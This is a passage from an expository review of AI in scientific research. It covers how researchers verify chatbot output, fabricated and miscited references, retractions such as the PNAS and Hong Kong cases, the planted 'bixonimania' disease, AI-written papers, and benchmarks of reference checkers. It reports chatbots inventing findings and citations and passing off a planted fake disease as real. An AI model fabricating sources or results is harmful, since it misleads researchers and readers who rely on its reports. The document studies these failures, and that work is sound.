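The same study counted how often scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise an answer. They did so after about a third of their requests, and slightly more often for writing tasks (38%). This is a poor measure of checking because it would include a request to shorten a paragraph and miss a scientist who opened the cited paper outside ChatGPT.

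Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 16 academics, from doctoral students to faculty members, who already used language models. Each spent 30 minutes on a research task they had already planned, such as finding authoritative sources or understanding a paper, while sharing their screen and thinking aloud. The team did not tell them beforehand that the study was about verification, since that might have made them more careful.

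The design of the tools often made checking difficult. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed more sources than they cited in the text, so a user could not easily tell what the extra sources supported. ChatGPT sometimes gave no references. Gemini had a function for double-checking its answers, but none of the participants who used Gemini tried it. Some answers did not match their sources. A sample of 16 is too small to estimate how often researchers miss errors, but the study shows that willingness to check is not enough if the tool doesn't make clear where a claim came from.

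Knowing the subject helps researchers catch AI errors, though sometimes it is only luck that they have the relevant knowledge. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarise a paper and reading that the paper had proved poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper analysed poems about environmental change from community workshops and never studied memory. Illingworth noticed the mistake only because he had written the paper.

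### A fabricated reference that survived repeated checks

Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit of fabricated references, said in an interview with 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* that he began that work after missing a fabricated reference in his own manuscript. He had used an AI chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal, and the chatbot inserted a reference to a paper that did not exist. Topaz studies AI, knew that chatbots invent references, and made a point of checking every citation. The manuscript then went through several rounds of revision and further checks before a journal editor questioned the reference.

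Topaz was using the chatbot to improve his prose, so he had less reason to expect a new reference than someone who had asked for sources. Naddaf and Quill describe a similar risk in using a language model to format a bibliography, because the model may reword titles, change DOIs or add references. An author who checks the references and then gives the manuscript back to the model would have to check them all again. Comparing the reference list before and after each edit would be quicker and reveal any additions.

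One case cannot show how common such failures are among careful researchers. But it makes survey answers harder to interpret, because Topaz could truthfully have said that he always verified AI output.

Searching for a suspicious reference may also give false reassurance, so opening the paper itself is a safer test. Researchers interviewed for Silverchair's *Five things researcher interviews taught us about AI and trust* said that the AI summaries in search engines increasingly confirm references that do not exist. These are individual accounts, and Silverchair sells services to publishers, but the accounts fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that Google Scholar lists some nonexistent papers.

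### How beliefs shape a search

People can also search one-sidedly without a sycophantic model. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants in total. Nearly all were members of the public recruited online, and one study used 346 undergraduates. None of the studies specifically recruited researchers.

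Leung and Urminsky first asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, including caffeine and nuclear energy, and what they would type into Google to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the search terms leaned towards one answer, usually the one the person already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match). Another 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and here the correlation was stronger, at 0.34. Only 8% of this group said they had chosen their search term to confirm a belief, and excluding them barely changed the result. Most of the group seem to have wanted an honest answer, but they still searched in a way that favoured a particular answer.

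Leung and Urminsky then assigned search terms at random to test whether the wording matters. For example, some participants searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad". Random assignment should make the two groups' beliefs similar beforehand, so any difference afterwards should come from the search. In a separate study, 774 people read answers that ChatGPT (using GPT-3.5) had given to the same pairs of terms. The table shows how far apart the two groups' beliefs were afterwards, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

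| Topic | After a Google search | After a ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |

ChatGPT's answers mentioned the opposing view, but readers still ended up closer to the side named in the query, so a brief caveat may do little to balance a mostly one-sided answer. A slanted search term alone does not seem to cause the effect. When 251 people saw the same balanced results under different search terms, their beliefs did not differ.

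The students' searches also affected which drink they chose. Each searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had searched for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

### What broader results changed

In a study of 130 people, those who searched twice held beliefs at least as closely tied to their original ones as did those who searched once. Leung and Urminsky had more success when they asked some of another 431 participants, before they searched, to consider how the opposite search term might have changed their view. This roughly halved the gap between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

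Changing the results had a more direct effect. In one experiment, 751 people wrote their own search term for the health effects of caffeine. Half then searched with it, and the other half had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people using their own term, a one-point difference in belief before the search corresponded to a difference of 0.64 points afterwards, compared with 0.55 points among those using the broad term. The improvement was statistically detectable but modest, and most of the original difference in belief remained.

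Leung and Urminsky also built two chatbots on ChatGPT and had 793 people ask one of them how age affects mental ability. They instructed one chatbot to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced answer in the same number of words, with pros and cons and several perspectives. People who used the balanced chatbot had a more positive view of ageing afterwards, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and rated its answers as equally useful and relevant. Developers could therefore make answers broader without users finding them less useful or relevant, at least on this subject.

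The study measured whether beliefs changed, but not whether they became more accurate. A balanced answer would mislead readers if the evidence overwhelmingly favoured one side. It is unclear how far the findings apply to scientists, who are trained in literature searching and have access to better databases. Scientists may hold firmer opinions about their own hypotheses, and Leung and Urminsky expect broader results to help less when people resist changing their minds.

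### Agreeable answers and unopened sources

A sycophantic model can make a person more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment that measures confidence and accuracy separately, using a game much like Wason's. About 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule (the numbers had to be even) from sequences that an AI agent showed them. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

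Confidence could rise in such a game even if the player reasons well. Suppose a player is undecided between "even numbers" and "even numbers going up by two", and that one in ten sequences of even numbers happens to go up by two. If the sequences are random examples of the true rule, each one that goes up by two multiplies the odds in favor of the narrower rule by ten. After two, the odds are 100 to 1, and the player should be 99% sure of the narrower rule. But if the AI chose the sequences to match the player's guess, they would look the same under either rule, and the player should still be undecided.

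The player mistakes selected examples for random ones. A scientist would make the same mistake by treating the favourable papers a chatbot provides as a fair sample. A number-sequence game cannot show how large this effect is for scientists, who can consult colleagues and run experiments.

Opening the cited papers would at least expose miscitations, but many people may not do it. Pew Research found that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears, according to Slashdot's *Google users are less likely to click on links*. Many of these ordinary users may have wanted only a quick fact, whereas a researcher preparing a paper has more reason to open the source.

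Researchers say they are wary of AI. *AI for content discovery and submission decisions* (2025) reports that in Springer Nature's 2025 survey, only 18% trusted AI recommendations of research content and 42% did not. According to Futurism, Wiley's surveys found that worry about hallucinations rose from 51% to 64% in a year, while use of AI also rose. But researchers who distrust AI in general may still trust a particular answer that comes with a neat list of references. To find out whether citations raise trust by themselves, researchers would have to show people the same answer with relevant citations, irrelevant ones or none, and record how much they believed it and which sources they opened.

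## AI-written papers in journals: text analysis and documented cases

People use the phrase "AI-written paper" both for a study whose author asked a language model to fix the grammar and for one that an AI system carried out from start to finish. Where the evidence comes from depends on how much the AI did. Suppose a researcher has measured how long patients stayed in green and white wards. If a model only edits the text, the evidence is still the researcher's own data and reading, unless the edit changes a claim or a reference. If the model writes most of the paper from the researcher's notes, it will probably supply the literature review too, so some of the references may be fake even if the measurements are real. If an AI system designs the study, analyses the data and writes it up, a reader has to check the results as well as the references.

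Most estimates of AI use in journals are based on the wording of papers. They cannot easily distinguish heavy editing from AI authorship, and they do not show who did the research.

### Estimating AI text from word frequencies

After ChatGPT appeared, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "pivotal" suddenly became much more common in scientific abstracts. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such shifts to estimate how much of the text in 1.12 million papers had been modified by language models. The papers dated from January 2020 to September 2024 and came from arXiv, bioRxiv and the Nature group of journals.

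The team measured how often each word occurred in sentences written before ChatGPT, and how often it occurred when a language model wrote similar passages. They then looked for the mixture of the two that best matched the newer papers:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

Here α is the share of sentences that a model wrote or substantially changed. For example, if a word occurred in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of sentences in new papers, α would be 25%. The real method combines many words, so a temporary rise in one word's popularity has little effect on the estimate.

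By September 2024, the estimate had reached 22% in computer science but was no higher than 9% in mathematics and in the Nature journals. Estimates were higher for papers in crowded research areas, shorter papers, and papers by first authors who often post preprints.

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) compared how often words appeared in PubMed abstracts with what earlier trends predicted, a method that needs no AI-written samples. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. This is a minimum because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the telltale words. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* cites a far higher estimate of 89% for biomedical papers at the end of 2025. Use probably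 grew quickly in between, but the 89% counts papers with any sign of AI help, so the two figures do not show how fast.

None of these methods can prove that a particular author used AI. In the invented example, AI sentences containing the word make up 1.25% of all sentences (25% of 5%), and human sentences containing it make up 0.75%, so more than a third of the sentences with the word would be human. Checking more words reduces the error, but some people naturally write like a chatbot, and others delete "delve" before submitting. The estimate for a million papers can still be accurate because it requires only the total. Zhao and colleagues' audit similarly involved estimating the number of hallucinated references without identifying them.

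AI wording is also a poor indicator of whether a paper's references are real. Zhao and colleagues estimated the rate of hallucinated references on arXiv at about 0.4% in August 2025, and by then models had modified a much larger share of the text.

### Good writing as a sign of careful work

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They identified each author's first abstract that showed signs of language model use, then compared that author's later output with that of similar authors whose abstracts showed none. The apparent users posted about 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN.

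The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions (43% to 89%, depending on the collection), which suggests that many authors use these tools to overcome a language barrier. Some of the increase may instead arise because scientists with several papers to finish have more reason to try a chatbot. The detector will also have misclassified some authors.

Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they did. Editors and readers could once treat sophisticated prose as a rough sign of expertise and effort because it was hard to produce without them, but a researcher with a weak hypothesis can now use AI to produce the same prose in minutes.

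Kusumegi and colleagues also found a benefit. After Microsoft added AI chat to Bing, the search engine led people to more books and to newer, less cited work than Google did. This seems to conflict with the prompting tests in which models favoured famous papers, but most of those tests asked models to recall references from memory, whereas Bing searched for them.

### Three retractions

In July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) retracted a commentary on clusters of immune cells in the membranes around the ageing brain. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) summarises the retraction notice. The commentary's two authors gave Microsoft Copilot the PubMed numbers of the papers they wanted to cite, asked it to turn them into formatted references, and did not check the result. Most of the dozen or so references in the published commentary could not be found in public databases.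 The authors had also used AI to make a figure, which broke the journal's rules.

A PubMed number contains no information about a paper's title or authors, so a model that does not look it up can only produce a guess. Ordinary reference software reliably converts these numbers into references. The commentary reported no experiments, so its argument depended on the papers it cited. But since the authors started with PubMed numbers, they may well have had real papers in mind that supported their argument. If so, Copilot replaced genuine sources with false ones rather than making up support for a baseless claim, and readers could no longer check the argument.

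In October 2025, a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong published a study with its own data, "Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong". Professor Paul Yip was the corresponding author. According to VnExpress' *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*, at least 20 of the paper's 61 references appeared not to exist. The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation* reports up to 24 that could not be verified. Yip said the student had used AI to help with the references and had not checked them.

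The first reference on the list was to an article on the changing role of women in the family and its implications for fertility, supposedly published in 2000. The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025) reports that a newspaper searched for it on Google Scholar and found nothing. The list also attributed another nonexistent paper to Yip, one of the people responsible for the manuscript, who could have recognised the mistake immediately.

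The main result of Bai et al. (2025) came from census data, not from these references. The paper used data from 1981 to 2021 to calculate how much of the fall in births was due to fewer women marrying, and how much was due to changes in the number of children that married and unmarried women had. Anyone with the census tables could repeat that calculation. According to The Standard, the publisher at first said that the findings were unaffected.

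But the paper also aimed to explain the decline using social theories and to advise policymakers. A census can show that fewer women married, but explaining why requires other research. Judging by its title, the invented article on women's roles would have supported this part of the paper. The journal retracted the paper on 15 December. Two days later, the university confirmed that AI had generated the nonexistent references, and Yip stepped down as associate dean, according to RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025).

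The third case is a paper that the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published in September 2025. It argued that biased algorithms can worsen inequities in health care, with examples from the pharmaceutical industry. Its only author was a high school student. According to the retraction notice of 28 May 2026, quoted by Retraction Watch (2026), the author used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" and did not verify them before submission. Several of the sources did not exist. The notice also cites evidence of peer review manipulation, but the publisher declined to give details.

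This paper depended on its references more than the Hong Kong study did, because it argued from published work rather than census data. The claim that biased algorithms can worsen inequities is widely accepted and may well be true, but the paper's false references gave readers no additional reason to believe it. AI's role is also more troubling than in the PNAS case, because if the author relied on a model to explain the sources, the model may have influenced the paper's argument as well as its reference list.

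Six weeks later, the same journal retracted another article for fake AI-generated references. According to Leiter Reports' *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026), an article in the journal *Bioethics* had exposed the problem.

### When the claim depends on the false references

A false reference does little harm to a paper's conclusions if the argument doesn't depend on it. The dental paper that wrongly cited Cabanac was about using ChatGPT to estimate carbon emissions from dental practices. Its co-author told Naddaf and Quill that the error did not affect the conclusions, and the journal corrected the reference without retracting the paper.

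In a literature review, the cited papers are the data, so an invented trial in a review of ward colour would be equivalent to an invented patient in a trial. Naddaf and Quill describe a proposal by David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini to treat nonexistent references in reviews and citation studies as research misconduct when the references directly support the findings.

Some retracted papers came close to this. The Transmitter reports on an article that defended private-equity investment in autism services, a disputed subject. Nearly two thirds of its references appear not to exist. In March 2026, the Bulletin of Palestine Studies announced the withdrawal of an article whose authors admitted using AI-fabricated sources (*Retraction Notice*, 2026). The editors concluded that both the article's bibliography and its "scientific foundations" had become unreliable.

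A paper can also make a disputed hypothesis look stronger by misdescribing its critics. Retraction Watch's *Controversial comet theory struck by two new retractions* (2026) describes a *PLOS One* paper with at least 43 incorrect references, a number one co-author acknowledged. Mark Boslough, an airburst expert at the University of New Mexico, said that the paper "completely misrepresented" published criticisms of the theory and cited papers he had co-written. Boslough has long opposed the group, so he is not neutral, but he knows what his own papers argued. Commenters suspected that the authors had used ChatGPT to format the article, but that would not explain who misrepresented the critics.

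### How an invented disease reached a medical journal

Bixonimania, a made-up disease, spread from the internet to chatbots and into a journal. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it to show students how language models absorb information. The disease supposedly darkened the skin around the eyes of people who looked at screens too long. Her team planted it in two blog posts and two preprints in 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

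The abstract of one preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reads like that of a normal randomised trial. It describes fifty participants divided into two groups, one of which received twelve hours of blue light a day for four weeks. The rest of the paper is obviously a joke. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that the text described itself as made up, that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and that the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The abstract also contains a clue, because it gives the wavelength of the "blue" light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which runs from green to red.

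Futurism reports that Gemini and ChatGPT were describing bixonimania as a real disease within weeks. Osmanovic Thunström found that a chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other explanations for red eyelids, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned screens.

In November 2024, bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). The researchers examined 250 patients at a hospital in India who had dark circles around their eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM). They called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited one of the preprints.

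Most of the study did not depend on this sentence, because its results on skin type, blood vessels and quality of life came from real patients. But the sentence directly follows a claim that long screen time contributes to dark circles and makes them worse. The study's own evidence for that claim was a correlation. Patients with mild dark circles averaged 3.1 hours of screen time and those with severe ones averaged 6.6 hours, but only 11 patients were in the severe group. People who use screens a lot may also sleep less or differ in other ways that could explain the correlation. A disease caused by blue light would supply the missing mechanism, so the false reference made a weak causal claim look better supported than it was.

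The journal later retracted the paper, with a notice about a reference to a "fictitious disease" (quoted in Futurism). The preprint, credited to three invented authors (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), stayed on Preprints.org for almost two years before the site withdrew it on 10 April 2026.

Osmanovic Thunström believes the journal article made chatbots' answers about the disease more confident, because the chatbots then had a peer-reviewed source. That is plausible, but she did not compare their answers with and without the article. It is also unclear whether Banchhor and colleagues found the preprint through an AI tool or an ordinary search. Either way, nobody who wrote, reviewed or edited the article seems to have read as far as the preprint's methods section.

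Retracting a false paper does not remove what a model has already learned from it. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns* (2025), Thelwall asked an older ChatGPT model whether claims from retracted or otherwise doubtful articles were true. It gave a positive answer about two thirds of the time, including for at least one claim that researchers had disproved more than ten years earlier. Some claims in retracted papers are true, so not all of these answers were wrong.

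### Machine-written papers and mass-produced studies

Bixonimania was a deliberate experiment, but search engines also list many machine-written papers that were not intended as tests. Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, searched for phrases that chatbots of the time often produced, such as "as of my last knowledge update". After excluding papers that disclosed AI use or had a legitimate reason to include the phrase, they had 139 questionable papers. Most were in journals that the main scholarly databases do not index, but 19 were in indexed journals. More than half concerned health, the environment or computing. Copies had spread to other archives and to social media, so removing the originals would have left copies online.

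The search could find only papers that still contained a chatbot's apology, so its count is a minimum for 2024. It would miss even more papers today because newer models rarely produce such apologies. Haider and colleagues warned that someone could deliberately fill Google Scholar with papers supporting a particular position. They did not find such a campaign, but the planted-document experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that research agents would be vulnerable to one.

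Real data can also give a hypothesis misleading support. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) examined papers based on NHANES, a large American survey of health and nutrition whose data anyone can download. They found 341 papers that followed the same formula, reporting an association between one factor, such as a nutrient or a blood measurement, and one disease. An average of four appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

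Diseases such as depression have many causes, so researchers who study one factor at a time can easily mistake a side effect of poverty or smoking for a cause. Testing many pairs of factors and diseases also produces some associations by chance. Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for the number of tests to 28 papers that each linked depression to a different single factor, and only 13 of the associations remained statistically significant. They also found papers that used only some years of the survey without explaining why. The authors may have tried several periods and kept the one that gave the most favourable result.

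The timing suggests that AI helped, since a language model can write both the analysis code and the paper, but Suchak and colleagues could not show that any particular paper used one. Paper mills and easier software for downloading the survey data could produce the same pattern. Whatever the cause, checking references would not reveal the problem. A researcher who believes that some nutrient prevents depression might count five genuine papers with real results as five independent confirmations, even though all five analysed the same survey participants.

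### False references in official reports

Governments and international organisations use the scientific literature to justify policy, so false references can spread beyond science. In May 2025, the US government's Make America Healthy Again commission published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that at least seven of its more than 500 references did not exist. Two of them were cited as evidence that drug advertising had led to more prescriptions of ADHD medicines and antidepressants for children. *The Washington Post* found that some web links in the report contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to citations, which is strong evidence that someone had used ChatGPT.

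The report also misdescribed real research. It cited one study as evidence about screens and sleep in children, but the study's lead researcher said the participants were college students. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government issued a corrected version, saying the substance was unchanged. The seven missing papers matter much more for the report's specific claim about advertising than for its general claim that chronic illness among American children is a serious problem, which had other sources. If officials can quickly replace the evidence for a claim without changing the claim, they probably did not derive it from that evidence.

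The World Bank withdrew a report on obesity trends after Retraction Watch asked about at least 14 references in it that do not exist. People had downloaded the report 133 times by then, according to Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references*.

### Papers openly produced by AI

Some papers written almost entirely by AI systems have passed peer review without any deception about their origin. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, that proposes ideas, runs machine-learning experiments and writes up the results. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major AI conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. They gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance.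 The team then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

The accepted paper reported that its proposed change to the training method, intended to help neural networks combine what they had learned, brought no consistent improvement. The agents in PseudoBench usually did the opposite when told to support a claim. However, people had chosen which three papers to submit, and workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does.

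Disclosing the use of AI did not prevent miscitation either. The paper credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 work by Goodfellow, but Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had introduced it in 1997. The team found the mistake when they examined the paper. They had good reason to look for such errors because they had announced that a machine wrote it, whereas readers of the Hong Kong paper had no warning.

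OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 shows the same advantage on a larger scale, although these were preprints that had not been peer reviewed. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the company withdrew three of them within a day. One had a sign error that undermined part of its reasoning, and the other two relied on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in one case to correct an outdated citation. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without trusting whoever wrote it, but a commentary like the one in PNAS can't be checked this way because its support lies in the papers it cites.

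### What brings a case to light

These cases show how false support can enter a paper and where it can spread, but not how often this happens, because each became public only after somebody noticed a problem and a journal or institution acted on it. Cabanac received an alert about a paper he had not written. The Hong Kong references attracted attention online, and the news covered the story because a well-known professor was involved. The historian of science Sarah Richardson learned about a paper's false citation of her only because the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to all six scholars affected. In Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), she says she suspects that most hallucinated citations are never discovered.

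The *Lancet* audit supports her suspicion. According to Columbia Nursing, publishers had acted on only about 45 of the 2,810 affected papers, so counting retractions would have missed nearly all of them. Retractions could also rise because editors have begun to check references, even if authors have become no more careless.

Public accusations are an equally poor measure. Retraction Watch reported that Sweden's national board for research misconduct dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI accused of including hallucinated references in a book. Dignum said the references were ordinary editing mistakes. But the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* could not explain the errors in their editorial on academic freedom, where at least 9 of 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors. The publisher retracted the editorial in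 November 2026.

Retractions also make fabricated references look more common than other problems, because an author can hardly dispute that a cited paper does not exist. A miscitation leads to an argument about interpretation, as in the comet dispute, and a one-sided but accurate reference list gives an editor no grounds for retraction.

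## Tests of tools that check references

Software can check a long reference list in a minute or two for very little money. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich (2026) put the cost of one conference-sized scan with the open-source tool RefChecker at about four US cents per paper. The greater burden is the time people spend on the results, because these tools flag many real references as well as false ones.

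### Where a check can go wrong

A complete check has five steps. The software first splits each reference into authors, title, journal, year and identifier. It then looks up the work, compares the reference with the record it finds, fetches the text, and checks whether the text supports the claim. Many tools stop after the comparison, so they can find fabricated references but not miscitations.

References extracted from PDFs are hard to split into their parts because the words often run together. Such errors caused most of the 939 phantom citations that İlter reported in survey papers and later withdrew. At least 652 of them were real works.

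The lookup fails for real works that the databases don't contain, such as many theses, technical reports and workshop papers. A database may also reject requests from a program that sends too many. A well-designed tool reports such a reference as unchecked, but *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), which introduces a newer checker, criticises existing tools for having no category for unresolved cases.

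A strict comparison flags harmless differences. Of the 828 references that Denny and colleagues examined for mismatched authors, 229 were correct in print but garbled in the publisher's database. For example, the name Chesñevar had become "Ches nevar".

A tool that compares references leniently accepts real titles with false authors, and looking up the identifier doesn't always help. One survey cited a real paper, Self-Refine, with the right identifier but an invented author list. İlter's software compared authors as well as titles, yet it flagged only two of the nine references that mixed real and invented details. Five of the other seven had titles so altered that the search didn't find the real paper.

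A reference-checking tool can't fetch the text of a source that is behind a paywall or on a website that blocks automated visitors. Even with the full text, the tool has to find the relevant passage and decide how much support is enough, which human experts also find difficult.

### Five checkers on the same references

Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on three documents with 104 references between them. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 correct and 33 problematic. The problems included wrong authors, broken DOIs and untraceable works.

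| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Correct references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the correct ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed the most problems. HalRef flagged 73% of the problematic references and 75% of the correct ones, so in this test its flags did not help distinguish between them. Its developer built it for papers in the ACL conference layout, which may explain the result if the test documents had other layouts.

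The test is small, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 problematic references, so the ranking could change with other papers. But every tool flagged more than a quarter of the correct references, so a researcher who deleted everything a tool flagged would lose a lot of genuine evidence.

### Artificial errors and real ones

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, built a larger test and their own checker. The checker first compares a reference with those it has already verified. If it finds no match, it searches the web, and if that doesn't confirm the reference, it searches sources such as Google Scholar and publishers' pages. A language model then compares the reference with what the search found, and the checker counts the reference as fake if the title, the authors or any other main field clearly doesn't match.

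The test has two parts. For the first, which is artificial, the team took tidy records from public databases and corrupted some of them, for example by changing a key word in the title or adding an author. The second contains 2,889 correct and 467 false references from real manuscripts. The table compares CiteAudit with GPTZero's commercial checker and three general-purpose models.

| Checker | False references caught, artificial | Correct references flagged, artificial | False references caught, real manuscripts | Correct references flagged, real manuscripts |
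|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |

CiteAudit did best on the real manuscripts. However, its developers labelled the references and wrote the rules for what counts as fake, which probably gave it an advantage. Newer models have since replaced the three general-purpose ones.

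GPT-5.2's results show that an artificial test can be misleading. The model never flagged a correct reference in the artificial part, but it flagged nearly half of the correct references from real manuscripts, where formatting is messier and details are often missing. Shi and colleagues also noticed that commercial models did not reliably search even when told to. They argue that their artificial errors resemble real ones because GPTZero caught 72.4% of both. But that comparison covers only the false references, and GPTZero's false alarm rate rose from 17.4% in the artificial part to 47.0% on real manuscripts.

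### Why most flags are wrong

False alarms matter so much because fabricated references are rare. Suppose 3 of every 1,000 references are fabricated, which is close to the rates that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central and arXiv. If a checker catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones, the number of flags is

0.95 × 3 + 0.01 × 997 = 2.85 + 9.97 ≈ 13

Only about 3 of the 13 flags are right. The other 10 point to real works.

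None of the checkers in either test came near a 1% false alarm rate on references from real documents. CiteAudit's rate of 5.2% would produce about 54 flags on the same 1,000 references, and again about 3 would be right. Three quarters of CiteAudit's flags were right in its own test of real manuscripts, but about one in seven references in that test was false.

A checker with these error rates is still useful, because looking up 13 references by hand is far quicker than looking up 1,000 and will find nearly all the fabricated ones. But it would be unfair to authors if an editor treated a flag as proof of fabrication and rejected the paper. If the errors are independent, a 1% false alarm rate gives a paper with 50 real references a 39% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

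A tool's flags are more often correct where fabricated references are more common. According to GPTZero, its tool flagged 90 of 300 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, and human checkers confirmed a hallucinated citation in 50 of those. Screening therefore probably works better on submissions than on published papers.

### Models that test their own links

A model can also check its references before a reader sees them. Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, a short program that tries to open a link and classifies it as live, dead but archived, probably invented, or unknown. They let three models use it while answering 435 questions from ExpertQA. The models could replace bad links and test the new ones.

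| Model | Broken links without urlhealth | Broken links with urlhealth | Links classified as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The table's count of broken links excludes links that urlhealth could not classify, for reasons such as paywalls, slow responses and sites that block software. The team opened 600 of these unknown links in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. Including such dead links would add one or two percentage points to each model's final rate, and presumably something to the rates without the tool as well. The improvement is large, but the true final share of broken links is probably above 1%.

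A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used urlhealth but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. In the model's final answers, 7.5% of the links were not live.

Urlhealth tests only whether a page opens. Rao and colleagues did not measure whether the replacement pages supported the answers. A model looking for a working link for a sentence it has already written may use any page that looks close enough, in which case the tool would turn an invented link into a miscitation.

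### Checking whether the source supports the claim

*BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for the last two steps. If the system can obtain the cited paper, it finds the ten paragraphs most similar to the citing sentence and narrows them down to three. A small language model then judges whether passages from these paragraphs support or contradict the sentence. Unclear cases go to a larger model, which considers each one five times and can decline to decide.

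The team tested BibAgent on 6,350 miscitations of 254 recent papers. A language model wrote the miscitations, and a second model and human experts checked them. Using GPT-5, BibAgent identified and correctly explained 98.8% of the miscitations, compared with 92.1% when GPT-5 simply read the whole paper. Using Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 3 Pro, BibAgent scored 100%.

A user should expect worse results, because BibAgent counted an item as correct if any one of three attempts was right. Under that rule, a system that is right on 75% of attempts would score 98% if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.25³). The team also revised or discarded any miscitation that the second model explained differently, which would have removed many of the ambiguous cases that make real citations hard to judge.

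A more serious gap is that all 6,350 items are errors, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes, so the test cannot show how often BibAgent flags a correct citation. *Hallucination Detector* has the same limitation. Its tool flagged 94 of 100 citations that experts already knew were fabricated, which gives a miss rate but no false-alarm rate.

If the source is behind a paywall, BibAgent collects other papers that cite it and treats their descriptions of it as votes. Highly cited papers and those in prestigious journals count for more. BibAgent gives no verdict if it finds fewer than six citing papers. Using GPT-5, it caught 80.3% of the simpler miscitations this way, while GPT-5 with web search caught 36.2%.

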